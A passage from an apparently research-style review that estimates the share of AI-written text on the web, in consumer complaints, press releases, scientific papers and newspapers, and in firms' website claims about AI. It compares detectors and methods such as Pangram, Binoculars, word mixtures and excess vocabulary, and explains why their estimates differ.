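The recent dip probably reflects AI sites that the classifier misses, rather than a real decline. When the website builder Wix overhauled its AI tool in September 2026, He and Govindan generated 67 new sites with it, and the classifier missed all of them. It also missed all the test sites they made with GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3. Pangram's commercial detector caught all the new Wix sites, but running it on 100,000 sites would cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. He and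 Govindan therefore treat their figures as lower bounds. The 15-page minimum is another reason to treat them that way, because it excludes many of the small sites where AI text is most common. Domains in the two least-linked tiers of Visokay and colleagues typically have 9 to 28 pages.

The team also searched Bing for 10,000 wikiHow article titles between February and August 2025. Of the 18,169 sites in the results with enough usable pages, 13.6% were mostly AI-written, and 63.5% of the searches had at least one such site in the top 20. An earlier version of the work, *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (He, Govindan and Madhyastha, 2025), reported about 10% in a smaller set of Bing results and 4.3% in Common Crawl. Some of the increase may come from the new method, since the team trained and tested the earlier classifier on only 120 sites.

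These sites ranked almost as well on Bing as the others, with a median position of 12 compared with 11. This is some evidence against Graphite's theory that publishers stopped turning to AI because AI articles rank badly, although Graphite studied Google, which matters far more to most publishers.

Two-thirds of the AI-written sites in the Bing results had a page in the Internet Archive before 2023. Some were abandoned addresses that new owners had taken over. HackySackGame.com, for example, was a parked page in 2013 and later offered advice on injuries. Other sites kept running and changed how they produced text. On 883 sites with enough archived pages from before and after ChatGPT's release, Binoculars flagged 5.4% of the earlier pages and 65.3% of the later ones. The second figure is bound to be high because the team selected sites that Binoculars had flagged, but the first suggests that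 most of them switched to AI text. On one car-maintenance site, every guide from after ChatGPT's release began with leftover formatting code of the kind that chatbots put around their output.

Much of this text seems to be published to make money. In the Common Crawl data, 79.6% of the mostly AI-written sites had a clear financial incentive, such as advertising or a service to sell, compared with 59.9% of the others. One advertising account received the revenue from 18 sites with more than 290,000 posts in total. Those posts amount to a lot of AI adoption when measured by pages, but they may all come from one person or firm.

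### From 10% to 33%

The two estimates for English pages come from the same archive, one month apart, and depend mainly on the same detector. The extra month accounts for about one percentage point of the difference at recent growth rates. Sampling should also matter little, because one estimate uses a simple random sample, which mirrors the crawl, and Visokay and colleagues weighted their results to do the same.

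Error correction looks like an obvious explanation, because Bestvater and colleagues made none. But it has little effect on their figure. With a false-positive rate of 1%, as in the crawls from before ChatGPT, and the benchmark sensitivity of 72.5%, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives

$$p = \frac{0.10 - 0.01}{0.725 - 0.01} \approx 13\%.$$

To reach 33% this way, open Pangram would have to miss 72% of AI pages. The correction also makes little difference to the higher estimate, because open Pangram's misses and false alarms nearly cancel out. The error rates in the fitted model imply that it flagged about a third of the English-only pages before correction. The raw flag rates therefore differ by a factor of three, and the difference must come from what each team fed to the detector or where it set the cutoff.

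A larger part of the gap comes from short pages. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which removes 42% of Common Crawl's captures. Pew had no such rule. As Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports* points out, Pew's sample included forums, home pages and category pages, where people have less use for AI writing. If English pages fail the length rule as often as other pages, and none of the failing pages were among the flagged 10%, removing them would raise Pew's figure to 17%. The true effect is probably smaller, because open Pangram must have flagged some short pages.

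The cutoff probably matters less. Bestvater and colleagues chose their cutoff of 0.2 to match the results of Pangram 3.3. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* uses the same model and treats scores below 0.16 as human, scores from 0.16 to 0.63 as AI-edited and higher scores as AI-generated. The 0.2 cutoff is near the bottom of the edited range, so lowering it to 0.16 would add only pages that score between 0.16 and 0.2. Visokay and colleagues chose the cutoff at which open Pangram flagged 1% of human benchmark texts. If that cutoff was much lower than 0.2, it would explain some of the difference.

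Text extraction is probably the largest remaining cause of the difference. Visokay and colleagues used a program that keeps the main text of a page and discards menus, footers and other repeated elements. Pew used Common Crawl's plain-text files, which keep those elements too. Open Pangram estimates how much AI has contributed to the text as a whole, so human-written menus and footers can pull a page's score below the cutoff. This could happen, for example, when a 300-word AI-written article is surrounded by 300 words of navigation links, opening hours and legal notices that a person wrote years ago.

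| English pages, summer 2026 | Share with AI text |
|---|---|
| Pew's published figure | 10% |
| Corrected for detector errors | 13% |
| Without short pages | up to 17% |
| Both adjustments | up to 22% |
| Visokay and colleagues, English-only and bilingual pages combined | 28% |
| Visokay and colleagues, English-only pages | 33% |

The 28% is the better comparison if Pew's English sample included pages that also contain another language.

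Visokay and colleagues estimate that open Pangram would flag 13% to 19% of English pages if they kept the short ones and skipped text extraction. Pew's 10% is below that range, which leaves at least 3 percentage points unexplained, although they write that the range "brackets" Pew's figure. Pew saved the full code of every sampled page, so it could settle much of this by extracting the main text from the 10,000 pages in the July sample and scoring them again.

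Until someone does that, about a third is the better estimate for English pages with a reasonable amount of text. For all English pages, including nearly empty ones, 13% to 19% seems more likely than 10%.

### Turnover and the recent acceleration

The AI share of the whole web depends on the AI share of new pages and on how quickly new pages replace old ones. Let $S$ be the stock share this year and $f$ the flow share. Let $u$ be the turnover, meaning the fraction of next year's pages that are new. If the surviving old pages are a fair sample of this year's pages, next year's stock share is $(1-u)S + uf$. Subtracting $S$ gives

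$$\Delta S = u\,(f - S).$$

The yearly change in the stock share equals turnover times the gap between the flow share and the stock share. If turnover is 20% and the flow share is 50%, the stock share grows by 8 percentage points in a year when it starts at 10%, and by 4 points when it starts at 30%.

Graphite found that the AI share of new English articles has stayed at about 50% since early 2025. Over the same period, the estimates of Visokay and colleagues for English-only pages imply that the AI share of existing pages rose from about 16% to 33%. This halved the gap between the share of existing pages and 50%, so growth in that share should have halved too. This table gives the turnover that would reconcile the two series.

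| | February 2023 to January 2025 | January 2025 to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average flow share, Graphite's articles | about 34% | 50% |
| Average stock share, English-only pages | 9% | 24% |
| Gap | 25 points | 26 points |
| Measured growth per year | 6.7 points | 10.8 points |
| Turnover needed | 27% | 42% |

The average gap was almost the same in both periods because the flow share was still climbing during the first. With constant turnover, average growth would have stayed near 7 points a year, with the rate falling from about 9 at the start of 2025 to under 5 by August 2026. Actual growth averaged 10.8 points a year.

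Pew's series shows the same acceleration at a lower level. The share of .com pages flagged rose by 1.9 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, then by 3.9 points over the next year. Most of that later rise came in the last six months of that period. Bestvater and colleagues used neither text extraction nor a statistical model, so neither could have caused the acceleration in their data.

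The flow share may be higher outside Graphite's sample, which contains only dated articles with special markup. At a turnover of 27%, it would have to average about 64% across all English pages. The share could plausibly be that high for product descriptions and small businesses' service pages. He and Govindan found many plumbers, heating contractors and clinics among the mostly AI-written sites. But Dolezal and colleagues found a lower share, 35%, in a much broader sample than Graphite's. They took only one page per site, though, which gives little weight to sites that publish AI text in bulk.

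Turnover may also have risen, because AI makes pages cheap to produce. Among older sites in the Bing results, those that were mostly AI-written had 2.3 times as many newly archived addresses after ChatGPT's release as before, while the other sites had 0.7 times as many. This is a direct sign of faster publishing, but the counts also depend on how the Internet Archive crawls sites, and a large increase in pages from AI sites should also have raised Graphite's flow share.

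The formula also leaves out rewriting. If AI rewrites a share $r$ of human-written pages each year, the change becomes $u(f-S) + r(1-S)$. Closing the gap between 7 and 10.8 points would take an $r$ of about 5%. That is too high for articles, since Graphite's detectors flagged only about 2% of articles dated before ChatGPT, including false positives. Home pages and service pages rarely carry a date, and their owners have more reason to refresh them, but nobody has measured how often they do.

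Old human pages might also be disappearing faster than AI pages, because their owners stop paying for them or because publishers block the crawler. The formula assumes that both kinds of page disappear at the same rate.

Finally, some of the acceleration could be detector error. When Visokay and colleagues let the false positive rate change over time in a pilot model, the late rise disappeared. Pew's comparison is evidence against detector error as the main explanation, because Pangram 3.3 flagged almost none of the early pages and still showed AI text increasing over time. But that comparison covers only seven crawls, and the rise it shows may not be an acceleration.

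Faster publishing and rewritten business pages seem the most likely causes, perhaps with some help from errors on bilingual pages.

### Dependence on one detector maker

Pew's 35% for dated pages matches the 35% that Dolezal and colleagues found for new websites, but both teams used Pangram's detector, so the match is weaker evidence than it would be if their detectors were unrelated. Visokay and colleagues used both Binoculars and open Pangram, but most of the information in their estimate comes from open Pangram. One of Graphite's three detectors is also Pangram's. Pangram gave a grant to Dolezal and colleagues and free research credits to Visokay and colleagues, who state that the company had no influence on their decisions and did not see the work before release.

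Shared mistakes are the bigger concern. Visokay and colleagues compared open Pangram with Pangram 4 on the RAID benchmark. Pangram 4 missed 36% of the AI texts that open Pangram had missed, but only 4% of those open Pangram had caught. If one Pangram model misses some style of AI writing, the others will often miss it too, and every study that relies on them will underestimate the amount of AI text by a similar amount. This is less of a concern for human text, because the two models do not share false alarms.

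The best evidence from outside Pangram comes from Graphite's other two detectors, Copyleaks and GPTZero, and from He and Govindan, who used Binoculars. He and Govindan's figure of 25.0% for sites new in early 2025 is reasonably close to the 17.6% of new websites that Pangram 3 labelled fully AI-generated in May of that year. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, but they come from very different methods, and both imply that around a fifth of new sites have mostly machine-written text.

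However, Binoculars did not flag most of the recent pages that open Pangram flagged. Binoculars is weak on AI-edited text and on the newest models, which could explain much of the disagreement. If so, most of the pages behind the 24% estimate contain either human writing edited with AI or text from recent models, and there is almost no evidence about those pages from any source other than Pangram.

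## AI writing in complaints, company text, science and news

A general web crawl rarely shows who wrote a page or when. Complaint databases, newswires and scientific journals usually record both, so researchers can use them to date AI writing one sector at a time. The latest estimates range from 9% of US newspaper articles in the summer of 2025 to 89% of biomedical papers in December 2025. As with the web estimates, much of the range comes from teams counting different things.

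### Complaints, press releases and job postings

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, studied four collections of text dated between January 2022 and September 2024: 687,241 consumer complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), 537,413 company press releases, 304.3 million LinkedIn job postings and 15,919 United Nations press releases. They used the word-mixture method, which estimates how much of the text a language model wrote or substantially changed.

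Before ChatGPT's release, the method attributed 1.5% of the complaint text to AI, presumably almost all in error. The share began rising sharply three to four months after the release, reached 15.3% in August 2023 and was 17.7% a year later. The pattern was similar in press releases. On Newswire, one of three distribution services in the data, the AI share peaked at 24.3% in December 2023 and was 23.8% in September 2024. On PRNewswire, which mostly serves larger corporations, it stayed at about 16% between those dates. In UN press releases, it rose from 3.1% in the first quarter of 2023 to 10.1% in the third, and to 13.7% a year later.

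A rise appeared in job postings after about five months. In the full sample, where large firms dominate, the AI share reached only 3% to 4%. Large firms often repost the same advertisement, so some of their text is probably older than its posting date. The team therefore focused on small firms, such as those with no more than two postings a year. Among these, the share peaked at 6% to 10% in July 2023, depending on the occupation. The paper's abstract lists a figure of just below 10% among its results for late 2024, but the job data end in October 2023.

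These lags probably overstate how long people waited to start using AI, because the share has to rise a few points above the method's usual error before the increase is clear. In tests on press releases with a known AI share, the estimates were off by up to 3.3 points (Liang, 2026, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*). The AI share of complaints grew by about 1.6 points a month between ChatGPT's release and August 2023. At that pace, a 3.3-point rise would take about two months, so some consumers may have started within weeks.

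Complaints are good for dating AI adoption because people usually send them soon after writing them. Other collections have a longer delay between writing and publication. Liang and colleagues also tried patent applications, but these stay unpublished for 18 months, so too few had appeared to support a firm conclusion.

### Firm age and region

Firm age and size were the best predictors of AI use in the job postings. Among small firms, AI use reached 10% to 15% in some occupations for those founded after 2015, but mostly stayed below 5% for those founded before 1980. Younger firms may be quicker to try new tools, but older firms are also more likely to have old advertisements to reuse, and the data cannot separate the two explanations.

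In the UN data, most regions reached 11% to 14% by 2024, and Latin America and the Caribbean reached about 20%.

In the US complaints, the AI share was 18.2% in highly urban areas and 10.9% elsewhere. More surprisingly, it was slightly higher in areas with fewer college graduates (19.9% against 17.4% in the third quarter of 2024), and this difference remained when the team looked only at highly urban areas. The comparison is between areas, so the complainants who use AI in areas with fewer graduates could all have degrees themselves.

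States differed much more, from 2.6% in West Virginia to 29.2% in Arkansas, with California and New York near 17%. Liang and colleagues suggest that small samples may explain the extremes. That seems doubtful for Arkansas, which had 7,376 complaints. If the complaints were written independently, sampling error should be only about one percentage point, or perhaps a few because the method cannot label individual complaints.

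Many complaints are not independent. McKenna (2026), in *How the CFPB Complaint Database Was Overrun*, compared 3.8 million published complaints and found that one in four came from 204 letters. If someone drafts a letter with a chatbot and 2,000 people in Arkansas send it, the state's AI share rises even though only one person may have used AI. A popular letter from before 2022 would lower the share. Researchers could avoid this by counting each distinct letter once.

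### Scientific papers by field

The same method's results vary widely across scientific fields. *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 1.1 million papers from January 2020 to September 2024. The papers came from arXiv and bioRxiv, where researchers post work before journals publish it, and from 15 Nature journals.

In computer science, the AI share of abstracts rose from 2.4% in November 2022, before ChatGPT, to 22.5% in September 2024. Electrical engineering reached 18.0%, the Nature journals 8.9% and mathematics 7.7%. The share was higher among first authors who posted at least three papers a year (22.9%) than among those who posted fewer (20.0%). These figures count substantial changes to the text and are meant to exclude basic spelling and grammar corrections.

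The estimated levels depend heavily on the AI text that researchers use as a reference. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, point out that two teams applied word mixtures to computer science abstracts from early 2024 and got 18% and 35%, after using different prompts and models to produce their reference text. A margin of error of one point around an estimate of 22.5% therefore covers only a small part of the uncertainty.

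Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, extended the arXiv data through 2025 and checked the word method against Pangram, the commercial detector. They wanted to test arXiv's decision to stop accepting unpublished review papers in computer science, which arXiv said it made because so many were AI-generated. Review papers did have more AI text than other papers, but there were so few of them that other papers accounted for 85% of the AI-generated total in 2025.

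The two methods give different dates for the spread of AI text. The table excludes review papers, and the percentages are the estimated number of AI papers divided by the total.

| Field | Method | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | Word mixture | 6.2% | 17.0% | 18.9% |
| Computer science | Pangram | 2.3% | 6.3% | 18.9% |
| Physics | Word mixture | 3.3% | 7.8% | 11.1% |
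| Physics | Pangram | 0.9% | 3.1% | 9.9% |
| Statistics | Word mixture | 3.1% | 7.7% | 9.3% |
| Statistics | Pangram | 1.5% | 3.3% | 11.8% |
| Mathematics | Word mixture | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Mathematics | Pangram | 0.3% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

According to the word method, growth in computer science nearly stopped in 2025. According to Pangram, the share tripled that year. (Elazar and Antoniak's text gives 23.3% for Pangram in 2025, which does not match their own counts, but the rise is steep either way.)

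Both methods used only titles and abstracts. Of the computer science papers Pangram had flagged, it labelled only 58% AI-generated when given the full text. Evidently some authors write the paper themselves and have a chatbot write the abstract.

The mathematics figures also show how widely estimates from the word method can vary. Liang and colleagues estimated 7.7% for mathematics abstracts in September 2024, while Elazar and Antoniak got 0.5% for 2024 with the same basic method. Even after subtracting the 2.5% that Liang and colleagues found before ChatGPT, their estimate is about ten times higher. Liang and colleagues fitted a separate model to each field, which may explain some of the difference.

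### Biomedical papers

For biomedical research, the estimates have risen from "at least 13.5%" to 89%, partly because AI use grew and partly because the method changed.

The lower figure comes from *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025), which applied the excess-vocabulary method to 15.1 million abstracts. In 2024, "delves" was 28 times as common as expected. A list of 291 rare words gave an estimate of 13.6%, and a list of ten common words, such as "crucial" and "additionally", gave 13.4%. The close match is reassuring because the two lists do not overlap.

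This lower bound varied a lot by country and by where the papers were published. It was about 20% for papers from China, South Korea and Taiwan and 5% for those from the United Kingdom and Australia. It was 21% for MDPI, a large open-access publisher, and 7% for *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Kobak and colleagues caution that native English speakers may use AI just as often but be better at removing words that sound unnatural.

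Holzwarth and colleagues, who share two authors with the earlier study, turned the lower bound into an estimate. The earlier bound was $r-h$, where $r$ is the share of papers that contain a listed word and $h$ the share expected to without AI. But some AI-assisted papers would have contained a listed word anyway, so AI cannot add those papers to the gap. Even if every AI-assisted paper contained one, the gap would be only $\alpha(1-h)$, where $\alpha$ is the share of AI-assisted papers. Therefore

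$$\alpha \ge \frac{r-h}{1-h}.$$

In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", compared with 33% expected. The simple gap gives a lower bound of 17% on the share of AI-assisted abstracts, and the new formula raises it to $0.17/0.67 = 25\%$. The team then lengthened the word list until almost every AI-assisted paper should contain at least one word on it, which brings the bound close to the true share. In simulated data with a known answer, the method was off by less than 2 percentage points.

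The team applied it to 1.2 million open-access papers. For full papers, it gives 19% for 2023, 52% for 2024, 77% for 2025 and 89% for December 2025. For abstracts alone, it gives 68% for December 2025.

The 89% counts every paper in which AI affected any part of the text, and a typical paper has about 5,000 words. To compare sections fairly, the team also sampled random 255-word passages. In December 2025, AI had affected 68% of passages from discussion sections, 32% from methods sections, and 40% from papers as a whole. The 40% figure is closer to what most people would mean by the AI share of scientific writing.

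A long word list also makes the estimate sensitive to small errors in the projection, especially in English-speaking countries, where most papers already contained a listed word before ChatGPT. In 2025, 96% of papers from these countries had one, and the published estimate of 37% AI use implies an expected share of about 94% without AI. An expected share of 95% would lower the estimate to 20%, and one of 92% would raise it to 50%. For other countries, the estimate is 72%, and a one-point error in the projection would change it by only a point or two. The gap is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

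Siler (2026) used a third method, which compares the density of AI-associated words in papers before and after 2022. Holzwarth and colleagues report that it gave 12% for 2023, 36% for 2024 and 57% for 2025 across four large publishers. AI-associated language was more common at lower-ranked institutions than at elite ones. A smaller study, *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026), estimated 15.3% of abstracts in that field for 2024 and 26.9% for 2025. All of these series kept rising through 2025.

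### Peer review and Wikipedia

In peer review, AI text appeared first at venues where reviewers work on AI. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) notes that the highest share Liang, Izzo and colleagues found at AI conferences, 16.9% of sentences, came from EMNLP 2023, a meeting on language technology. Reviews for Nature journals showed no significant rise in AI text. Liang's dissertation also reports that proofreading with ChatGPT cannot by itself explain the increase at the conferences.

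Wikipedia had less AI text. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, set two detectors to flag 1% of older articles. The detectors then flagged just over 5% of new English articles and smaller shares of new articles in German, French and Italian.

### Newspapers

About 9% of articles in US newspapers contained AI text in the summer of 2025, according to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. The team ran the AI detector Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September. Pangram labelled 5.2% of them AI-generated and 3.9% mixed. Two of the paper's authors, Bradley Emi and Max Spero, developed the detector.

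AI text was much more common in smaller papers, at 9.3% for those with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% for larger ones. It also varied by owner, from under 1% at Hearst to over 15% at Boone Newsmedia. Advance Publications used AI in 81% of its weather reports. The company probably makes decisions like that, so the number of AI articles is a poor measure of how many reporters chose to use AI. Only 1,453 of the 34,608 named writers, or 4%, had any AI text in their articles.

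Pangram flagged AI use in 8% of English articles and 31% of articles in other languages, mostly Spanish. Mistaken flags on machine-translated text probably do not explain the gap, because Pangram's AI scores went down on average when the team machine-translated 300 English articles.

The team checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI, so relying on newspapers' own statements would have missed nearly all of this use. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, twelve allowed it and two banned it.

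Because one summer of articles cannot show when adoption began, the team also used 44,803 opinion pieces from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*, going back to August 2022. Pangram flagged 0.1% of the pieces from 2022, 3.4% of those from 2025, and just under 1% overall, or about 430 pieces. If the papers published at a steady rate, roughly four in five of the flagged pieces appeared in 2025, so AI use rose much later at these papers than in press releases. Much of this use came from guest authors such as politicians and executives, and almost none came from regular columnists.

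In at least one case, a reporter seems to have republished older articles in AI-assisted versions, with dates that did not reflect the age of the original stories. The team found the human-written originals, from 2021, in the Wayback Machine.

### The sectors compared

| Sector | First clear rise | Latest AI share | Date | Method and unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US consumer complaints | Early 2023 | 17.7% | August 2024 | Word mixture, share of text |
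| Press releases on Newswire | Early 2023 | 23.8% | September 2024 | Word mixture, share of text |
| Press releases on PRNewswire | Early 2023 | about 16% | September 2024 | Word mixture, share of text |
| Job postings by small firms | Spring 2023 | 5–10% | October 2023 | Word mixture, share of text |
| UN press releases | Mid-2023 | 13.7% | Third quarter of 2024 | Word mixture, share of text |
| Computer science abstracts | 2023 | 22.5% | September 2024 | Word mixture, share of sentences |
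| Abstracts in Nature journals | 2023 | 8.9% | September 2024 | Word mixture, share of sentences |
| Reviews at an AI conference (EMNLP) | 2023 | 16.9% | 2023 | Word mixture, share of sentences |
| Computer science papers, without reviews | 2023 | 18.9% | 2025 | Pangram, share of abstracts |
| US newspapers | No earlier data | 9.1% | Summer 2025 | Pangram, share of articles |
| Opinion pieces in three national papers | Mostly 2025 | 4.6% | Summer 2025 | Pangram, share of articles |
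| Biomedical papers | Early 2023 | 89% | December 2025 | Excess vocabulary, share of papers |
| Civil engineering abstracts | By 2024 | 26.9% | 2025 | Excess vocabulary, share of abstracts |

The word-mixture rows from August and September 2024 are the easiest to compare, because they use the same method and end at about the same time. Even there, a gap of three or four points may be error, and each collection needed its own AI reference text. Press releases on Newswire clearly contained more AI text than articles in Nature journals, but the difference between press releases and computer science abstracts is too small to show which contained more. The job posting data end almost a year earlier, so their lower figure does not show that recruiters used AI less than publicists did.

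The two newspaper rows can be compared with each other, and the difference is large. They are harder to compare with the Pangram row for computer science, because the newspaper rows cover whole articles and the Pangram row covers only abstracts, which are more likely to be AI-written than the papers themselves.

The 89% for biomedical papers is not comparable with any of the other rows. The closest match to a share of text is the estimate for random passages, 21% in 2024. This is about the same as the figure for computer science abstracts in September 2024, so biomedicine no longer looks like an outlier by this measure.

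### Saturation or missed text

Liang and colleagues found that the growth of AI writing in complaints and company text levelled off from late 2023. They suggested that the people and firms willing to write with AI may all have started already, or that newer models may write text their method could no longer detect.

The evidence for the levelling-off is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. It is clearest for press releases, where the AI share on two services was flat for nine months. The AI share of complaints still rose 2.4 percentage points in the last year of data, after rising almost 14 points in the nine months before. The share of UN press releases written with AI rose by a third in the last year, and the job postings data end too early to show anything about 2024.

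Continuing the complaint series would not settle the matter, because a change in the AI share could just reflect a change in which form letters were circulating. McKenna found that three in five of the published narratives from 2025 matched another word for word. The CFPB received 6.6 million complaints that year, more than twice as many as in 2024, and 88% were about credit reporting, according to Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026). In August 2026 the bureau announced that it would stop publishing the narratives, as ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB ends publication of consumer complaint narratives* (2026) reports. Nobody seems to have published a comparable later series for press releases.

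Scientific papers are the next best test for 2024, because much the same team used the same method on papers from the same months. The AI share of computer science abstracts rose from 18% in February 2024 to 22.5% in September, so the method could still detect growth. If newer models had made it miss a quarter of AI text by September, Newswire's true share would have grown from 24% to 32%, but the true share in computer science would have reached 30%. That gain of 12 points in seven months would be over one and a half times the average pace since ChatGPT's release. This is possible, but a real slowdown in press releases is the simpler explanation.

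In 2025, however, the word method found almost no growth in AI use in computer science papers, while Pangram found that the AI share had tripled. Anyone with only the word-based figures would have concluded that the field was saturated. Newer models may use fewer of the words the method counts, or authors may remove them. Authors may also have moved from having AI edit their abstracts to having it write them, which would affect Pangram's count more. In that case, the number of authors using AI could have stayed the same while they relied on it more.

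Changes in vocabulary fit the first explanation. Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, tracked 80 terms associated with AI in 1.25 million MDPI articles. The terms became more common up to 2024. In 2025, some declined while others kept rising. A method that depends on the declining words will miss growth that a broader list can detect. This may be why Holzwarth and colleagues, who started from 379 words, found that AI use in biomedical abstracts rose from 31% in 2024 to 53% in 2025.

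Invented citations provide a check on AI use that does not depend on writing style. Chatbots sometimes make up references, and researchers can look for cited works that do not exist. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) reports that the steepest rise began in mid-2024 and that growth continued until the data ended in August 2025. By then, 0.39% of citations on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, a similar site used mainly by social scientists, were invented. Fields with more AI-style wording also tended to have more invented citations (a correlation of 0.44). The count depends on how people use AI, since asking a chatbot to polish a paragraph rarely produces a new reference. It also depends on how often models make up references, so if newer models do this less, the count would understate the growth in use.

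AI use in press releases probably did level off in early 2024, but that is weak evidence of a lasting limit. AI use in scientific writing kept growing for at least another year, and in opinion writing it had barely started. The plateau Graphite found in web articles is a separate case, because it relies on trained detectors that still caught nearly all the output of recent models in Graphite's tests.

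Press releases would be the best place to look for renewed growth because they are public and dated, and they name the company. A team could run a current detector on 1,000 Newswire releases from each quarter since 2022. If the share flagged as AI-written was still about the same in 2026, companies' use of AI for this kind of writing did level off within about a year of ChatGPT's release. If the share had doubled, the plateau in the word-based estimates would be a poor guide to where adoption stops.

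## AI tools and AI claims on organisations' websites

Researchers can collect two kinds of evidence of AI use from archived websites without a text detector. They can read what an organisation writes about AI, and they can search the page code for AI tools such as chatbots. By 2024, about 12% of firms with websites in four European countries had described some kind of AI activity on their sites, but only 1% to 2% had mentioned generative AI. Researchers can use page code to date a tool's arrival to within weeks if an archive captures the site often, but only for tools that run on public pages.

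### Finding the sites and sorting the statements

Researchers first have to match firms to web addresses. Large European studies take the addresses from Orbis, a commercial database of companies, and then collect pages from the live sites or from an archive. *The Internet Never Forgets* (2025) describes a public dataset, built from the Wayback Machine, that covers 11,277 North American firms for an average of just under eight years each.

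Researchers then need to decide what each mention of AI means. An accountancy firm that drafts its letters with a chatbot uses AI. A software company that sells a chatbot has an AI product, and a consultancy that blogs about the future of AI may do neither. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) prints a prompt for separating these cases in companies' earnings calls, which researchers could adapt for websites. The prompt instructs a language model to reject "AI revenue grew 30%" because it concerns a product, and "generative AI is transforming the industry" because it is market commentary. A company's worry about data privacy with AI tools passes because it concerns the company's own adoption. But that company may not have adopted any AI tools yet, so passing the filter isn't enough to show adoption.

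### German-speaking countries in 2022

For *Epidemic effects in the diffusion of emerging digital technologies*, Dahlke, Beck and colleagues (2024) scraped the websites of 1.14 million firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland in early 2022. A keyword search found 247,846 paragraphs that mentioned AI. The team labelled 3,000 paragraphs by hand as "deep" or "superficial" and trained a classifier on them. Deep paragraphs described AI staff, AI products, internal processes or the use of another company's AI. Superficial ones, such as news items and podcast announcements, only gave information. The team counted a firm as an adopter if its website had at least one deep paragraph.

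By this standard, 1.5% of firms had adopted AI. Another 0.7% had only superficial mentions, so counting every firm that mentioned AI would have raised the total by almost half. Surveys at the time put adoption at around 10% in several European countries. Dahlke and colleagues attribute the gap to firms rarely mentioning minor uses on their websites.

The classifier correctly labelled 91.67% of the 204 firms in a test sample. However, if only 1.5% of firms are adopters, a program that labels every firm a non-adopter is right 98.5% of the time. The test sample presumably contained a far higher share of AI firms than the population does, and the classifier's accuracy on it doesn't show how far off the 1.5% estimate might be.

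A single scrape of a firm's website can't show when the firm adopted AI. A firm with an in-depth paragraph about AI in 2022 could have started using it in any earlier year. Pastor-Merino, Martínez-Barbero and Domenech (2025), in *Detecting AI adoption at scale*, used a language model to classify Spanish companies' websites from 2023 and 2025. Two scrapes like these can place a firm's first mention of AI within a two-year window.

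### Four countries from 2016 to 2024

*The Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence Across Firms* (Garbers and Gregory, 2026) uses Common Crawl to follow about three million firms in Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg over nine years. Garbers and Gregory got the pages through ISTARI.ai, a web-scraping startup that employs or is affiliated with four of the 2022 study's seven authors. ISTARI.ai aimed for up to 35 pages per site per year and got 6.1 on average.

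Garbers and Gregory gave a language model, Magistral Small, each page with its year and a definition of AI from a European Commission expert group. The model classified whether the firm used AI and gave a short reason. They instructed it to ignore common security services such as CAPTCHA tests, which would otherwise have made many ordinary sites look like AI users. For firms classified as using AI, the model then assigned one or more roles and types of technology.

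The share of AI-active firms rose from 1% to 12%, and the mix of roles changed. The last two columns of this table show the published role shares multiplied by those totals.

| Role | Share of AI-active firms, 2016 | 2024 | Share of all firms, 2016 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses AI in its own products or processes | 14.4% | 46.6% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Builds AI applications | 49.4% | 41.2% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
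| Develops core AI technology | 15.2% | 3.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

In 2016, a website that mentioned AI usually belonged to a firm that built or sold it. By 2024, firms that used AI were the largest group. The first row is better for dating adoption by ordinary businesses, because the 12% total also includes many AI suppliers.

Garbers and Gregory think generative AI probably caused the faster growth after 2022, but their figures suggest that it accounts for only a small part of the total. The share of AI-active firms that mentioned generative AI or conversational systems rose by 8.9 percentage points from 2016 to 2024, so it was at least 8.9% in 2024. It was at most 15.3%, the share for robotics and autonomous systems, which were the third most common type. Since 12% of all firms were AI-active, between 1.1% and 1.8% of all firms mentioned generative AI or conversational systems. The true figure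 could be higher, because the model put 43.6% of AI-active firms in a catch-all "other" category and could not identify any type for about 12%. ChatGPT's release may also have led firms to start advertising older kinds of AI that they had been using for years, in which case part of the acceleration is in what firms publicised.

### Errors in the yearly series

Once Garbers and Gregory classified a firm as AI-active, they kept it in that category for every later year. They reasoned that firms rarely give up AI and that the series would otherwise fluctuate because the few pages used for each firm differed from year to year. But the rule prevents the series from showing firms that drop AI, and it makes false positives permanent. If the model wrongly flagged 0.2% of firms for the first time each year, those errors would add up to almost 2 of the 12 percentage points by 2024.

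Two people checked the model's labels for 967 pages. They disagreed with 59 of the 487 positive labels (12%) and none of the 480 negative ones. But they saw the model's answer and reasoning before giving their own answers, which makes agreement more likely. A blind check would be more convincing, especially for the negative labels.

The other tests of how often the model misses firms used easy cases. The model recognised 384 of 385 firms with web addresses ending in .ai and 525 of 528 known AI startups, but companies that sell AI say so on their home pages. A furniture maker that uses AI to forecast demand might mention it only in one paragraph of an annual report, which may not be among the six pages in the data.

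### Exaggeration, silence and missing firms

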